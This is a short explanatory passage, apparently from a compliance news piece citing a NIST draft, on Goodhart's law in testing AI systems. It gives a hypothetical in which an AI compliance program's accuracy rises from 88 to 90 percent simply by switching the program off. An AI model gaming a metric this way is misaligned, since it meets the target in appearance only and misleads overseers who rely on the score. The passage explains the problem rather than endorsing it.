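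A single accuracy figure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, which a NIST draft on testing AI systems discusses, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If the publication paid its vendor for accuracy on compliance, the vendor could raise the score from 88 to 90 percent by switching the program off.
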